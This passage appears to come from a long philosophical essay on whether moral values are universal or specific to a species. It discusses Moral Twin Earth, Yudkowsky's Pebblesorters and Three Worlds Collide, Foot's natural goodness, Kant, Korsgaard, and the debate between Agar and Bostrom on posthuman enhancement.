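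Cora Diamond, an American philosopher influenced by Wittgenstein, gave an example that makes the ordinary concept of a human being seem more than a bias. People do not eat their dead. A corpse can't think or suffer, so none of the properties that Singer lists explains why it is not food. He could say that eating the dead would upset their relatives, but they would be upset because they already think of a human body as something one does not eat. Grau adds the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's example that a child has a right to learn a language, but a chimpanzee that could learn one does not. Both examples suggest that the concept of a human being has a role in moral thought that no list of mental capacities could fill.

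Savulescu instead points out that people disconnect the feeding tubes of patients who will never regain consciousness, and infers that what they really value is personhood. Grau replies that stopping such treatment doesn't obviously show that people place no value on the patient's life, and that Savulescu has ignored all the practices that count against his view. McMahan had asked whether practices in the treatment of the dead challenge moral individualism, or the reverse.

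Diamond's example is good evidence of what people value but weaker evidence of what they should value, because the women in Darwin's hive could also point out how much of their lives depended on their duty to kill their brothers. But someone who rejects the human practices for this reason has to apply the same test to the practice of reducing pain.

### Correction from outside

Williams thought it "a total illusion" that a source outside human life could approve some human attitudes and condemn others. In one sense this is hard to deny, since any judgement a human being makes is a human judgement, including the judgement that some alien is wiser. But it doesn't follow that nothing outside the human standpoint can correct it. A woman remembering a summer thirty years ago can learn from an old diary that she has remembered it wrongly. The diary is not part of her memory, but she accepts the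 correction because she already thinks that notes made at the time are more reliable than recollection.

Aliens could correct us in the same way. Suppose they bring records of four hundred worlds on which a practice that humans cherish, such as inheriting wealth, always led to war. A resister who cares about his grandchildren could study the records and change his mind. The correction would come from outside, but it would appeal to concerns he already had. Williams's view allows for this, since he accepted that we might meet creatures whose view of us we could respect, and he thought people could reflect on their own reactions and partly change them.

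Such changes can be larger than Williams's tone suggests. Nagel pointed out that some people become vegetarians after reading Singer because they find it inconsistent to care a great deal about human pain and hardly at all about animal pain. He thought reasoning had changed what they cared about, not just how they pursued it. Williams could say that they already had some sympathy for animals and that reflection drew it out. Either way, a person who starts from a human standpoint can end up giving much less weight to being human.

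Suppose the aliens tell us that grief is worthless, and none of their facts or arguments inclines anyone to agree. According to Williams's theory of reasons, we would have no reason to stop grieving. A realist could hold that the aliens might still be right, because having only one standpoint doesn't make it correct. But she would have to admit that we could not tell whether the aliens had discovered the truth about grief or had just never felt it.

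## Whether an alien's word for "good" means what ours does

Aliens can correct human moral beliefs only if both species are talking about the same thing. Suppose a translator reports that aliens call grief "worthless". If the translation is accurate, they are denying something we believe. But if their word means something closer to "no help in raising a clutch of eggs", their claim may be true without contradicting our belief that grief has value.

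### How a word attaches to a property

Some moral realists, called naturalists, think goodness is part of the natural world and that people can investigate it much as scientists investigate heat. G. E. Moore, a British philosopher, objected in 1903 that no definition of "good" in natural terms seems to work. A person who knows an act will produce the most happiness can still sensibly ask whether it is good. That would be a silly question if "good" just meant "producing the most happiness".

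In the 1970s Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed a theory of meaning that seemed to offer a way around Moore's objection. People used the word "water" long before they knew any chemistry, so it doesn't mean "H2O". But water is H2O, because that is what they were drinking and washing in when they used the word. Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, where the lakes contain a different liquid, XYZ, that looks and tastes the same as water. People there use "water" to refer to XYZ. If a visitor from Earth says there is no water on the planet and a local says there is plenty, both are right, and once they understand the chemistry they will see that they don't disagree.

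Richard Boyd applied this idea to morality, and *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step* (Horgan and Timmons, 1996) sets out his theory in order to attack it. According to Boyd, a word refers to whatever property regulates its use, through causes that tend over time to make what people say with the word roughly true of that property. For "gold", these causes include tests for recognising gold, teaching, and deferring to experts. If some property of actions, such as meeting human needs, has shaped what people call good in a similar way, "good" refers to that property, even if nobody can define it.

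Boyd's theory gives realists much of what they want. It implies that two people with very different ideas about goodness can both be talking about goodness, and that if they contradict each other, at least one is wrong. The same holds for two scientists with very different ideas about electrons.

### Moral Twin Earth

Horgan and Timmons imagine a planet that differs from Earth in its morality instead of its water. They grant for the sake of argument, though they don't believe it, that on Earth the property that regulates the use of "right" is producing the best results, and that all humans would become consequentialists if they reflected well enough. On Moral Twin Earth, people also use "right" to decide what to do and to praise and blame one another. But there, duties that do not depend on results regulate the word's use, and careful reflection would lead everyone to a theory of such duties.

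An Earthling now says that it is right to push the large man off the footbridge to save five people, and a Twin Earthling says that it is wrong. If Boyd's theory is correct, the Earthling means roughly that pushing him produces the best results, and the Twin Earthling means that it violates a duty. Their statements would then both be true, so the two should stop arguing once a linguist explains this to them, as the people arguing about water did. But most readers feel that the explanation would not end the argument, because the two would still disagree about whether to push the man.

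In their 1996 paper, Horgan and Timmons use Martians in place of Twin Earthlings. They think that humans and Martians who traded and lived together would translate each other's moral words and argue with each other about morality. They call a theory chauvinistic if it ties a word's meaning so closely to one group's use that it treats people who really disagree as talking about different things. The complaint comes from the philosophy of mind. If "pain" referred to a particular state of human neurons, a Martian with a silicon brain could not be in pain, even if he screamed when he touched a hot stove.

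R. M. Hare, a British philosopher, had made a similar point in 1952 about a missionary who lands among cannibals. The cannibals have a word for commending people, which they apply to those who collect a lot of scalps, while the missionary would apply it to the meek. Hare thought the missionary should still translate the word as "good", because otherwise he and the cannibals could not disagree about whether collecting scalps is good.

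The argument applies to more than Boyd's theory. Naturalists hold that the natural facts settle the moral facts. According to *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* (Freiman, 2014), the thought experiment purports to show that, on any naturalist theory that gives moral words a definite reference, the moral facts differ between worlds with the same relevant natural facts. On such a theory, a push on one footbridge could be right and a push on another wrong, even if the two were alike in every detail.

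*One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases* (Sinhababu, 2018) removes the second speaker. In its example, you have survived a spaceship crash, and at first nobody knows which of two planets you came from. It seems to you that pushing the man is wrong. A nurse then tells you that your ship came from the planet where total happiness regulates moral words, so the crash must have damaged your moral judgement. It would be odd to conclude from the origin of your spaceship that pushing him is right after all.

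### Explaining the disagreement away

One way to defend naturalism is to question whether readers' reactions to these cases are good evidence. Jorn Sonderholm argued in 2013 that they are unreliable, and Horgan and Timmons replied to him in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. They treat intuitions about meaning the way linguists treat a speaker's sense that a sentence is ungrammatical, as evidence that is often strong but can be wrong. Muñoz (2014), in *Moral Language and Moral Discovery*, credits another critic, Janice Dowell, with undermining the argument. Dowell points out that speakers' intuitions about meaning are good evidence only for languages they know, and nobody speaks Twin English. This is a good objection to relying on readers' intuitions about an imaginary language, but it has less force against Sinhababu's case, in which the survivor wonders about a word she uses herself.

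Another defence is that the two speakers are in conflict but needn't mean the same thing by "right". A husband driving home says that the coast road is prettier, and his wife says that the motorway is faster. They may both be correct and still argue about which to take. The Earthling and the Twin Earthling could be in the same kind of conflict, since one wants to push the man and the other wants to stop him. This is plausible, and it lets Boyd keep his theory of reference. But realists wanted to say that when people argue about slavery, one side is mistaken, and this kind of conflict doesn't require anyone to be mistaken.

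Other philosophers change the theory of reference. *Against and For Ethical Naturalism* (2022) says that David Brink, an ally of Boyd's, proposed a different account partly because naturalists had struggled to make sense of moral disagreement. A naturalist might say that moral words refer to whatever fits the platitudes that people on both planets accept, such as that nobody ought to do what is wrong. Horgan and Timmons reply that platitudes like this do not identify a particular property, since the one about wrongness fits consequentialism and a theory of duties equally well. Adding more specific claims, such as that right acts usually benefit people, would narrow the reference, but it would also rule out some aliens, which brings back the charge of chauvinism.

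Geirsson (2005), in *Moral Twin-Earth and Semantic Moral Realism*, agrees that Boyd's theory is untenable but argues that Horgan and Timmons have failed to show this with their thought experiment.

The most troubling case for Boyd's theory may be a disagreement between two humans. Horgan and Timmons quote Putnam's account of his disagreement with Robert Nozick, who believed that all government spending on welfare, including public schools, is wrong. Both men had thought hard about the question, and more thought seemed unlikely to bring them to agree. If different standards regulated their moral words, Boyd's theory implies that these two colleagues, who had argued about justice for years, had been talking about different things. Readers who would accept that conclusion about Martians may reject it here.

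### The pebble sorters

In *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), who writes about artificial intelligence, told a parable that makes the conclusion Horgan and Timmons reject look reasonable, at least for some aliens. His Pebblesorters are a species that cares above all about building correct heaps of pebbles and scattering incorrect ones. They cannot explain what makes a heap correct, but the reader can work out that a heap is correct when it contains a prime number of pebbles.

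The Pebblesorters' intuitions work well for small heaps. Seven pebbles form a single row but not several equal rows, so a heap of 7 is correct. Eight pebbles form two rows of four, so a heap of 8 is incorrect, and every Pebblesorter can see this. Larger heaps are harder to judge. Three thousand years ago a leader named Biko declared a heap of 91 correct, and his followers built many more. Over the following centuries educated Pebblesorters came to feel that 91 was wrong, and they scattered all these heaps, including Biko's original heap of 91 precious gems.

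Biko was wrong by his own standard. His 91 pebbles can be arranged in seven equal rows of thirteen, so the heap has the same fault as the heap of 8. He did not have to adopt anyone else's values to discover this. Two countries later fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957 pebbles. It ended when a philosopher set a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19, and the side that had favoured 1,957 reluctantly gave way. The argument worked because 19 × 103 is 1,957, though nobody in the story says so.

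Some Pebblesorters, the Heap Relativists, say that opinions about heaps have merely drifted and that nothing makes 91 really incorrect. They are wrong about 91, but they are right to warn that the artificial minds their species is about to build might have different ideas about heaps. Other Pebblesorters find this absurd. Most assume that a very intelligent machine would see that 8 is incorrect and so would not build heaps of 8, and that even a machine Biko had programmed to build heaps of 91 would eventually notice the error and rewrite its own goals. But a machine could know that 91 is 7 × 13, and know that its makers care about primes, and still go on building heaps of 91.

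In other posts from the same summer, Yudkowsky argued that "right" works much as "prime" does. It names a fixed standard that humans care about but cannot state in full, and that includes life, happiness, freedom and fairness. "Right" doesn't mean "whatever humans approve of", so a drug that made every human enjoy cruelty would not make cruelty right, just as a drug that made every Pebblesorter love heaps of 8 would not make 8 prime.

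On this view, humans can make moral mistakes and correct them, just as the Pebblesorters corrected their mistake about 91. But the Pebblesorters are not making a moral mistake. If a human tells one of them that it is wrong to let a child starve for the sake of a heap, the Pebblesorter can agree and still go back to the heap, because he wanted to know whether it was prime.

### Is this relativism?

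Some of the first readers thought the parable supported the Heap Relativists. One commented that even if the Pebblesorters are really tracking primes, there is no particular reason to use that standard instead of some other.

Horgan and Timmons distinguish two kinds of relativism. On standard relativism, one person can say that eating children is wrong and another that it isn't, and both can be right, because each statement is implicitly relative to the norms of a group. Yudkowsky rejects this. He thinks "eating children is wrong" is true no matter who says it, as long as they use "wrong" in our sense. On conceptual relativism, two groups' words differ so much in meaning that nobody can translate one into the other. Yudkowsky's view of aliens is much closer to this. Horgan and Timmons accused Boyd and Brink of chauvinism, and they could make the same charge against Yudkowsky.

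Yudkowsky has a good answer for the Pebblesorters. A translator who used "right" for their word would give them bizarre beliefs about morality, when they really have mostly accurate beliefs about numbers. But the Pebblesorters are an easy case because their word has so little to do with how they treat one another. If an alien word instead helped its speakers to keep promises, reward friends and punish traitors, translating it as "right" would be much more natural, even if they applied it to acts we find appalling.

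The view also requires that humans share a standard. Yudkowsky thought they largely do, because they have the same evolved psychology. If Putnam and Nozick would still have disagreed after all possible reflection, "just" would have named a different standard for each of them, and neither would have been mistaken about his own.

Calling Yudkowsky a relativist is therefore partly right. On his theory, what is right does not change when attitudes change, whereas the price of a diamond does. But human attitudes do explain why our word refers to this standard, and the standard has no authority over a creature that doesn't care about it. Many moral realists cared more about that authority than about the word having a fixed meaning.

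### Three Worlds Collide

Yudkowsky wrote the novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) "to illustrate some points on naturalistic metaethics". In it, a human spaceship meets two alien species. The crew call the first, a crystalline species, the Babyeaters. *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, the opening chapter, gives them an evolutionary history much like those that Darwin and Street imagined. Their ancestors produced hundreds of young at a time, kept them together in pens and could not feed them all. Adults ate most of the young, and the tribe treated parents who hid a child or favoured their own children as traitors. The emotions that enforced this practice later also supported honour, friendship and loyalty.

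The Babyeaters' children can talk, and they scream and try to escape when the adults come to eat them. About one in a hundred survives. By the time the Babyeaters had the technology to limit themselves to one child each, they regarded the killing as a holy sacrifice, so they kept doing it. They love their children, and overcoming that love is part of what they admire. They have also had centuries of peace and are good scientists.

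The Babyeaters' word for "good" literally means "to eat children". When the human ship does not fire on them, they send a message that the ship's computer translates as "You have not kicked us, therefore you eat babies". This keeps the reference to eating children but makes a friendly remark sound insane. A translator who went by how the Babyeaters use the word would have written something like "You have not attacked us, so you must be good", which makes it clear why they said it but leaves out what they think goodness involves.

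One officer asks whether the crew could persuade the Babyeaters that they are wrong, and a colleague answers that he doesn't think it works like that. The science fiction writer Peter Watts noticed in *In Praise of Baby-Eating* that the crew are sure eating babies is wrong but have surprising trouble saying why.

The Babyeaters first try to persuade the humans to eat their own children, with a long argument that is part essay and part poem. They want to appeal to universal principles instead of instincts that might differ from one star to another. If humans had hundreds of children and ate nearly all of them, they argue, natural selection would act more strongly, and humanity would evolve faster and survive longer. The crew point out that the Babyeaters could have thousands of children each and evolve even faster, but have never tried. Their ancestors were also eating children millions of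 years before anyone had heard of evolution. The argument is not their real reason for eating children, so refuting it would not change what they do.

The human captain had considered writing a similar message to the Babyeaters, and he would have had the same problem. They already know the obvious thing he could tell them, that the children suffer terribly.

### The species that abolished pain

The other aliens, the Superhappies, use the same biological system for genes and thoughts, and they share thoughts and feelings when they have sex. They have abolished pain among themselves. When they learn about the Babyeaters, most of their crew are too distressed to go on working.

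Readers discussing *The Super Happy People (3/8)* quote the Superhappies' spokeswoman, who tells the captain that humans still permit bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles, and that her people share this suffering when they learn of it. If a child anywhere is in pain and calls for it to stop, she says, they will answer, even if it takes 65,536 ships. She regards human parents who let their children get hurt much as the humans regard the Babyeaters.

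By this point the three species understand one another fairly well. The Superhappies at first assume that humans enjoy childbirth, but soon correct the mistake, and they accurately predict that negotiations with the Babyeaters will fail. The Superhappies' spokeswoman and the human officer responsible for keeping the crew sane recognise that they use the same laws of probability. This understanding does not bring the species closer to agreeing about what to do with the children.

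One reader objected that the three positions are less symmetrical than they seem. Humans already dislike pain, so they may see a life without it as a better version of their own values, whereas the Babyeaters feel no such attraction to human life. Another replied that the Babyeaters probably dislike suffering too but think the duty to eat the young matters more, just as humans may think governing themselves matters more than ending minor pains. The Babyeaters' love for their children fits this reply. If the reply is right, the three species care about some of the same things but give them different weights, like the humans and the impartial judge in the case of the distant planet.

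A third reader found a reply that the captain should have made. The spokeswoman admits that her people have put off removing their own sympathy with pain, because excluding pain would complicate a simple ability to feel what others feel. The captain could have said that humans hesitate to remove pain for a similar reason, because they don't know what else they would lose. That might have moved her, since she already has that concern. It would give her a reason to wait and study humans more carefully, but once she was confident of removing pain safely, she would want to go ahead.

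The Babyeaters' children are the best reason not to treat the story as a meeting of three cultures that each deserve respect. When a crew member starts to say that humans cannot impose their standards on the Babyeaters, the officer who wanted to persuade the Babyeaters slaps him. She asks whether it would be right for the Babyeaters to eat human children just because they wanted to. The young Babyeaters are trying not to be eaten, so deferring to "the Babyeaters" means siding with the adults against the children.

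The Superhappies propose that all three species change. The Babyeaters would eat their young before the young became conscious. Humans would give up pain and start to eat their own unconscious young, and the Superhappies would adopt some of the other two species' values. The Babyeaters refuse, and the Superhappies plan to change them by force. In one of Yudkowsky's two endings, humanity submits to the changes. In the other, an officer stuns the captain and the crew blow up a colony's star to cut the Superhappies off from the rest of humanity. Neither ending depends on anyone being persuaded that their own values were wrong.

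### Alternative normative concepts

The philosopher Matti Eklund argues in *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017) that this problem arises for realists who think that moral facts lie outside the natural world, as well as for naturalists.

Eklund begins with the role of a word like "ought", which people use to conclude their deliberations. Someone who decides that she ought to visit her father normally sets out to visit him, and other people may blame her if she doesn't. A hypothetical community has a word, "ought*", that guides action in exactly the same way but picks out different acts. Perhaps the Babyeaters have such a word, and it applies to eating one's children. It can then be true both that nobody ought to eat their children and that everybody ought* to, and both species can know this.

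Suppose a human who knows all this wonders whether to live by "ought" or "ought*". If she asks which one she ought to use, the answer will probably be "ought", just as a Babyeater who asks which one he ought* to use will probably get the answer "ought*". She wanted to know whether one of the concepts was privileged, but each question relies on the asker's own concept, and she has no neutral word in which to ask.

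Even if what people ought to do is independent of anyone's attitudes, what they ought* to do may be just as independent. The Pebblesorters' standard is objective, since whether a number is prime does not depend on what anyone thinks of it. The same is true of whether a number is even, so a species that built only even heaps would be guided by an equally objective standard. Humans could therefore be tracking an attitude-independent standard of value even though nothing in the world makes it better than the standards that other species track.

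Eklund aims his argument at what he calls ardent realism, the view that reality itself favours some ways of acting over others. He suggests that an ardent realist could say that a word's role in guiding action determines what it refers to. Any word with the same role as our "ought" would then refer to the same thing, and a word like "ought*" would be impossible. The Earthling and the Twin Earthling would also be talking about the same property, which would explain why they seem to disagree about the footbridge.

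This solution is neat, but it is hard to see why using a word to decide what to do should connect it to one particular property. Even if it does, and humans and Babyeaters are talking about the same thing, at least one of them is badly wrong about it. We can't tell which from the theory, and we still need to answer Street's question about why evolution would have led either species to the truth.

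A less ambitious realist could stop looking for a privileged concept. She knows what she ought to do and cares about doing it, and it may not trouble her that the Babyeaters care about something else. Yudkowsky would probably be satisfied with this. She could add that there is no further question about whose concept is privileged, because every question she can ask uses either "ought" or "ought*", and she can answer them all. She may be right, but then she can't also claim that reality supports her against the Babyeaters, since that claim would also need a third word that she doesn't have.

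## Values that hold only for one kind of creature

Some philosophers think humans lose nothing if no universal standard of value favors them over the Babyeaters. In their view, a standard of value always belongs to some form of life, so human morality is not defective for fitting only humans. An owl that sees only as well in the dark as a healthy human has something wrong with its eyes, but the human does not, because each is judged by the standard for its own species rather than a universal one.

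### Wolves hunt in packs

Field guides are full of sentences like "wolves hunt in packs". The American philosopher Michael Thompson argued that these sentences have a logical form of their own, and Millum (2006) explains the idea before criticising it. The sentence doesn't mean that all wolves hunt in packs, since a lone wolf would not make it false. Nor does it mean that most wolves do. Thompson pointed out that mayflies breed shortly before they die, although most of them die much earlier and never breed. Such a sentence describes how a kind of creature lives, and people can use it to judge an individual:

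- Wolves hunt in packs.
- This wolf eats what the pack catches but never joins the hunt.
- So there is something wrong with this wolf.

The philosopher Philippa Foot based a theory of morality on this pattern in *Natural Goodness* (2001). According to Schwartz's *Natural Goodness and Normative Evaluation* (2017), Foot thought a feature was good if it was an "Aristotelian necessity" for the creature's life, meaning that some good in that life depends on it. A peacock's tail qualifies because it attracts females. But Foot did not think every truth about a species sets a standard. Blue tits have a blue patch on the head, but if the patch does nothing for them, a bird without one is only unusual.

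These judgements concern a feature's usual role, not an individual's luck. As Levy (2009) explains, a slow deer is defective even if a fast one happens to run into a trap. A defect also need not harm the animal that has it. A honeybee that finds nectar but does not dance to direct the others to it is defective, even though she may live as long as any other bee.

### From wolves to promises

*Foot's Grammar of Goodness* explains that Foot treated moral goodness as a special case of natural goodness, and vice as a natural defect of the human will. People need help from one another that they often can't compel, so they need to be able to rely on promises. Someone who breaks promises lightly is therefore defective in much the same way as a wolf that does not hunt.

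Foot took an example from the memoirs of the Russian anarchist Peter Kropotkin. An anthropologist hired a man who believed that a photograph took something out of a person, and had to promise never to photograph him. One day, while the man was asleep, the anthropologist badly wanted a picture but kept his word, although nobody would have found out. A utilitarian may struggle to say what harm the photograph would have done. Foot could say that breaking the promise would still have been bad, just as slowness is bad in a deer even on a day when it does no harm.

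In *On Virtue Ethics* (1999), Rosalind Hursthouse turned this into a test for character traits. A trait is good in a social animal if it helps the animal survive, helps its species continue, contributes to the animal's characteristic enjoyment and freedom from pain, and helps its group function well. Courage and honesty seem to do these things for humans. Hursthouse was less sure about a benevolence that ignores family and species. Its defenders would have to show that creatures like us could still raise children and hold communities together if we had it. Sidgwick thought any rational mind could recognise universal benevolence, but on Hursthouse's approach, whether it is a virtue in humans depends on how it affects the life of our species.

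If Foot is right, Darwin's hive example does not undermine human morality. A worker bee who spares her brothers is defective as a bee, and this is compatible with judging a woman who kills hers to be defective as a human being. If humans had evolved like bees, the standard of human goodness would have been different too, so their new beliefs need not have been mistaken. This standard is parochial but attitude-independent, since a wolf that will not hunt is defective whatever anyone thinks of it. It also differs from the species loyalty that Williams defended, because a zoologist can judge wolves without being loyal to them.

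But Foot's theory is harder to accept when applied to the Babyeaters. Humans might still be right to rescue the children, because kindness is a human virtue. Yet if eating most of the young is how Babyeaters live, an adult who eats them does nothing wrong by the only standard that applies to him. Foot could reply that a creature able to talk and reason has a good of its own beyond the survival of its tribe. She said something like this about humans, who can choose not to have children without any defect of will. But the more she relies on that reply, the less the habits of the species determine what is good.

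### Which habits belong to the species?

It is also unclear whether biology supports Foot's judgement about the wolf. The philosopher John Hare thinks it does not, according to Moral Apologetics' *John Hare’s God’s Command, Section 4.4.2, “Good Roots and Good Wolves”*. In his view, whether a trait is adaptive depends on circumstances, so there is no definite answer to how common it ought to be in a species.

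Suppose that hunting uses 1 unit of each wolf's energy and that a pack of ten divides its catch equally. If nine wolves are already hunting, a tenth might add only 5 units to the catch. Its own share would rise by 0.5, so it would do better to rest. But if two wolves would catch nothing and three would catch an elk worth 60 units, the third wolf's share would rise by 6, so it would do better to hunt. Selection could then preserve both hunters and idlers. It would be true both that wolves hunt in packs and that some wolves live off the hunting of others, and we could not conclude from biology that the idlers were defective.

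In a related objection, Millum argues that evolution gives the best account of what a trait is for, and that we should prefer this account where Foot's judgements differ from it. He concludes that natural goodness and moral goodness are different things. Foot said that she did not mean "function" in the evolutionary sense, and she can reject many ugly conclusions on that basis. For example, deceit might have helped human ancestors to reproduce without being part of a good human life. But she then needs another way to decide which of the things humans regularly do are part of a good human life, and it is hard to see how she could do so without relying on moral beliefs.

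### The rational wolf

John McDowell asked in "Two Sorts of Naturalism" (1995) what would happen if a wolf acquired reason. An ordinary wolf joins the hunt because that is what wolves do. A rational wolf can imagine lying in the sun until the others bring down an elk, so it can ask why it should do its share.

Wolves do need to hunt together, but the wolf can point out that the pack will eat tonight whether or not it goes. McDowell compared the sentence "human beings have thirty-two teeth", from which it does not follow that any particular human has thirty-two teeth. Similarly, wolves in general may need something that this wolf does not. Even if this wolf does need it, the wolf still has to decide whether to treat that need as a reason.

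McDowell thought that once a creature can reason, facts about its species no longer have unquestioned authority over what it does. But he did not conclude that the wolf should stay in the sun. A good upbringing can teach it to see a companion's hunger as a reason to hunt, and it can examine that reason using other values it has learned. He called the result a "second nature". Foot might add that a wolf who asks for a reason already has one if it understands what its companions need. She had once denied that moral judgements necessarily give people reasons, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) notes that she later changed her mind.

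A rational bee is a harder case for both of them. Suppose she has learned to see the approach of winter as a reason to kill her brother, and none of her other values gives her a reason to spare him. Her second nature is as well developed as the wolf's. McDowell's account explains how she could question any of her values by drawing on the others, but it does not guarantee that she would ever spare her brother.

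### Kant on other planets

Immanuel Kant thought that the bee could use reason to work out what to do, without any help from her upbringing. He also took life on other planets seriously, speculating in 1755 that the inhabitants of Saturn think more clearly than humans and that those of Mercury are duller. Thirty years later, in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, he wrote that the command not to lie applies to all rational beings, not only humans.

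Kant argued that a moral law applies to people whatever they want. It cannot depend on sympathy, love of family or fear of pain, because another rational being might have none of these. If we set aside what such feelings contribute, only the idea of a principle that holds for everyone remains. Kant concluded that people should act only on principles that they could will as universal laws. Suppose a man wants to borrow money by falsely promising to repay it. If everyone who needed money did the same, nobody would believe such promises, and his plan could not work.

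This argument assumes very little about a being's psychology, only that it can act on principles, refrain from acting on its desires, and regard itself as free to do so. But specific duties depend on further facts about the being. In 1798 Kant imagined rational beings on another planet who could think only out loud. The command not to lie would apply to them, but they would find it very hard to deceive anyone. Kant's argument for helping others is that a man who refuses to help will one day need help himself. A creature that never needed anything from anyone could apparently will a world in which nobody helped.

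The bee's principle may pass Kant's test of universal law, since every worker could kill her brothers each autumn without making the practice impossible. But Kant also held that one must never treat a rational being merely as a means. This rule protects the drones only if they can reason, in which case it plausibly forbids killing them for their honey.

Kant still has to show that a rational being who ignores the moral law has made a mistake in reasoning. A Pebblesorter might prove theorems perfectly and break every promise that keeps him from building a prime heap, and it is hard to find the step at which his reasoning fails. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant called our awareness of the moral law a "fact of reason", and many readers think he had given up trying to derive the law from anything more basic. If so, he had good evidence that some human beings were aware of the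 law, but none that any inhabitants of Saturn were.

### Good for some creature

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard combines Kant's respect for individuals with the idea that value belongs to living things. In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), she argues that everything good is good for someone, where "someone" can be any creature to whom things matter. Grass is good for a rabbit and a rabbit is good for a fox. Nothing is good for the universe, because it has no interests. So if a person says humans are more important than rabbits, Korsgaard asks to whom, since each is probably more important to itself.

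This does not leave each species with its own morality. Korsgaard thinks that when people pursue what is good for them, they treat it as worth pursuing and expect others to respect it, simply as creatures for whom life can go well or badly. Life can also go well or badly for rabbits, so it would be inconsistent to deny that their good matters. A creature can have this claim on others without being able to reason, though reason enables humans to recognise it. The drones are therefore protected if anything can be good or bad for them, whether or not they can reason.

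Korsgaard's view also gives us a reason to doubt the judge who would kill a city's children to save ten billion distant creatures. If everything good is good for someone, it is doubtful that adding up different creatures' gains and losses produces a larger good, because there may be nobody for whom the total is good. The judge could still reply that each of the ten billion has a claim to live, and Korsgaard's objection to adding does not settle how to treat their claims and the children's.

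Sidgwick's careful egoist would object at an earlier point. He wants his own happiness but never says anyone else has a reason to respect it, so he does not seem inconsistent when he ignores the rabbit. Korsgaard thinks nobody can act rationally on such limited terms. That may be true of most people, who resent it when others ignore their interests, but it is less obviously true of every possible rational being.

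### Agar's case against becoming posthuman

What is good for a creature may change if the creature does. The philosopher Nicholas Agar used this idea to argue against radical enhancement. Blackford (2021) reports in *Destiny and Desire* that Agar's examples of existing human limits include Albert Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's running and Jeanne Calment's 122-year life. Agar approves of enhancement that takes people up to or near such limits, but objects to enhancement far beyond them, which could make people posthuman.

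Agar calls his view species-relativism. He holds that experiences and ways of living which members of one species properly value may lack value for members of another. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011) reconstructs his argument roughly as follows:

- Humans should promote or honour their own values.
- What members of one species properly value may lack value for another.
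- Radical enhancement may create beings who are not human.

So radical enhancement may create lives that lack value for human beings, and people should not pursue it.

Agar's conclusion goes from what "may" happen to what people should not do. It relies on a precautionary principle, that even a small chance of a very bad outcome can justify avoiding a policy. Philosophical Disquisitions points out that such a principle is incomplete until someone specifies how bad the outcome must be, how strong the evidence for it must be, and what people should do about it.

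In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* (2014), Agar says that there is nothing objectively inferior about being a posthuman, or even a chimpanzee, but that his particular values make it unwise for him to become either. He loves Jane Austen's novels because of what he learns from them about human beings, and a posthuman might think them worthless. Agar also holds that posthumans would have full moral status, so his view does not justify mistreating them.

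Blackford accepts that there are no objectively authoritative values but questions whether humans share enough values for Agar's purposes. Most people love their children and want to be safe, but otherwise their values differ greatly. People can hold human values without valuing staying human, and many dislike their human limits. Agar defines a species by who can breed with whom, and Blackford doubts that a clever or long-lived person would have to stop breeding with ordinary people. These objections seem right. Agar's remark about Austen would be just as persuasive if the enhanced reader still belonged to *Homo sapiens*.

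### Values we cannot yet grasp

Nick Bostrom (2008) thinks that human values themselves give many people reasons to become posthuman. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, he defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general capacity (healthy lifespan, intellect, which includes the appreciation of music and humour, or emotion) far beyond what any human could now reach without new technology. He claims that some posthuman lives could be very good and that many people could benefit from having one, but not that every such life would be good.

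A believer in natural goodness may object that what is good for a thing depends on its kind. Shores (2009), in *Will becoming posthuman be like becoming a new species?*, quotes Bostrom's own illustration of this objection, that it would not be good for a clover to grow into a rhododendron. But a clover has no values, so nothing about rhododendrons could appeal to it, whereas a person can care about health or understanding and find that the human body limits both.

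Bostrom replied to Agar in a letter that appears in *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report* (2007). He used the philosopher David Lewis's theory that, roughly, something is a value for you if you would desire to desire it when perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. Some of your values may therefore be things that you have never been acquainted with and that your present mind cannot grasp. The theory makes value depend on human dispositions, but it allows that only a posthuman could fully realise some human values.

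Agar had objected that a posthuman's better mind does not oblige people to adopt its values, any more than a dog's better nose obliges them to adopt the dog's values. Bostrom agreed that people should not defer to just any posthuman, since it might be clever but morally corrupt. He wanted them to examine the values they already have.

### The reversal test

Even so, people may misjudge how well their present lives realise those values. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of electricity customers in California, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. The customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of those with reliable service, 60.2 per cent preferred to keep it, and only 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Of those with less reliable service, 58.3 per cent preferred to keep it, and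 only 5.8 per cent chose the more reliable one. Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as wrongly judging an option to be better because it is the existing one.

Their test for this bias applies to anything that can go up or down, such as intelligence. If someone thinks raising it would have bad consequences overall, we ask whether lowering it would be good. If they think that would be bad too, they have to explain why the present level is better than the levels just above and below it. Most possible levels are not, so without an explanation we should suspect bias.

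People can sometimes explain why a human trait should stay as it is. Making everyone four inches taller would bring little benefit and would require new doors and clothes. The size of the heart relative to the body is probably about right, because evolution would have corrected a much worse ratio. Bostrom and Ord think this evolutionary explanation fails for intelligence, because a bigger brain needed energy that our ancestors could not spare, and food is now easy to get.

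They also offer a version that takes the drawbacks of change into account. Suppose a poison in the water slightly damages everyone's brain, and a permanent gene therapy makes up for the loss. Most people would approve of the therapy. Years later the poison begins to disappear, so everyone will become cleverer than they were before the poisoning. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent this. But then it is hard to see why using the therapy would have been bad if there had never been any poison.

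This is a strong argument against people who oppose any increase in intelligence, but Agar favours moderate enhancement, so he never claims that the present level is exactly right. Bostrom and Ord admit that their test is less decisive about very large changes, because a wide range of levels is more likely to contain the best one. They could respond by repeating the poison story until people were far cleverer than any human has ever been, then asking at which stage someone should have kept the poison. Agar compares gradual enhancement to gradual dementia, which people have reason to resist even though no single day of it makes much difference.

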